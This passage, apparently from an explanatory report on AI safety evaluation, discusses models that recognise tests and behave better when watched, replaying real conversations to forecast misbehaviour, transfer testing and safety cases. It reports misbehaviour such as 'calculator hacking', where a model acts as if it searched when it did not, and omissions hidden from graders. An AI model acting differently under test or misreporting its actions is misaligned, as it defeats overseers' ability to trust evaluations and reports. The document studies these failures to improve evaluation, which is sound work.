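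Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 99% of tests, mistakes 5% of real use for a test, never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and misbehaves 4% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.04% in tests and 3.8% in real use, which is 95 times as high. In the earlier bound, $c$ must be at least 95, because situations that look real to the model are 95 times as common in real use as in tests. If the model recognised every test, no finite $c$ would exist. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues more generally that if a test reveals that it is a test, two models can behave identically during testing and differently afterwards.

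Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that open models often detect tests, but much less well once the experiment separates a prompt's format from its context. When the researchers steered models along an internal direction that distinguishes tests from real use, safety improved on prompts resembling real use and got worse on those resembling tests. They recommend giving a model pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one written like a test and the other like real use, and reporting the difference in its behaviour.

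### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check how well the earlier counts had predicted its behaviour. On all three measures of whether the model recognised a test, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

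Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

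The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the predictions were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though that assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI says it has since addressed.

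This method covers uses that no test designer thought of, provided they already occur in the data. The study excluded business accounts, outside software that calls the model, and conversations with attached files, so its sample would not have included a research project with a failed experiment recorded in its files. Even if it had, the graders labelled only the final reply and might not have noticed if the model had failed to mention the experiment.

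In a separate experiment closer to such projects, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a model to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, another model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

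### How to test for transfer

Replay can show what a model does in familiar uses, but a developer also needs to know whether safety training reaches tasks it left out. OpenAI's run without health conversations tested this for one domain. A fuller version could proceed as follows:

1. Sort the evaluated tasks into families that differ in the same ways as the unevaluated tasks do, for example in length, format and where the evidence is. Suppose there are six.
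2. For each family, train a copy of the model whose safety data leaves out that whole family. The training for skill should still include it, because the unevaluated task will also have had such training.
3. Train two further models with the same amount of compute, one with no safety data and one with safety data from all six families. The first is the control, and the second shows how much improvement was possible.
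4. Before looking at any results, write down the expected failure rate for each left-out family and the result that would count as a failure to transfer.
5. Measure each copy on the family its safety data left out, and compare it with both of the other models.
6. Predict the failure rate on the real unevaluated task, then have experts check a random sample of that work.

The written predictions keep the developer from explaining away a bad result. Williams and colleagues had written theirs down, so they had to report that one of their three hypotheses was not supported.

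The experts will miss some failures, so the developer should mix in reports with known omissions to measure how many they catch. If the experts find 30 of 50 planted omissions, they catch about 60%. If they find no failures in 300 real reports, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1.7%, instead of the 1.0% that would apply if they caught every failure. Fifty planted omissions give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, and if the true rate were 45%, the limit would be 2.2%. Planted omissions may also be easier to spot than those a model has learned to hide from a grader.

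This design needs eight training runs, or 24 if the developer does each one three times to see how much the results vary by chance. Checking 300 reports at four hours each takes 1,200 hours of expert time. A developer would probably have to use a smaller model for the training runs, which adds the assumption that the larger one would respond the same way.

Even if safe behaviour transfers to all six families, it could still fail to transfer to as many as 39% of similar families, at 95% confidence. The limit is this high because each family counts as only one independent trial, however many prompts it contains. Reducing it to 5% would take 59 families, all showing transfer. The calculation also assumes that the unevaluated task is a random draw from the same pool, but it is unevaluated because it is unusually hard to check.

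The expert sample avoids that problem, but it can't find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This still won't reveal failures that depend on tools or abilities absent from all past conversations.

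### From test results to a case for release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to state how the test results bear on untested tasks, and the published figures often don't allow this. Kaur made a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers. Only one result came with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none came with the information about related prompts needed to interpret it.

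Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, and on 4 prompts the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic's report does not give the number of bad responses, so a reader can't calculate how often a user, who receives a single response, would get a bad one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the word "evaluability" for how far developers can trust that test results will hold in real use. Reflection compares safety evaluations with real use by how often Beam says it is being tested. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look contrived and that Beam may act differently outside them. Jailbreak tests are an exception, since a model that points out an attempted jailbreak may be resisting it well.

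This comparison can show that a test is bad but can't confirm that it is good, because, as Reflection acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without saying so. It also provides no evidence about tasks that the evaluations never covered. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour before release and the actual rate afterwards, which would be easier to check. A record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to believe the next one, as long as the model's abilities and uses have not changed much. Such a record would be least reliable in cases like OpenAI's long-running model, which failed in early use in ways its existing tests had missed.

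In the running example, a defensible safety case could combine the 3,000 clean coding summaries with the 300 research reports in which experts found no omissions. If the experts catch 60% of omissions, the overall rate of hidden failures is at most about 0.26%, and if they catch 45%, it is at most about 0.31%. The developer would have to state that these figures apply only to the present model and mix of work. Without the expert check, the developer would have to defend an assumption such as $c = 50$ or report that the rate could be as high as 10.1%.
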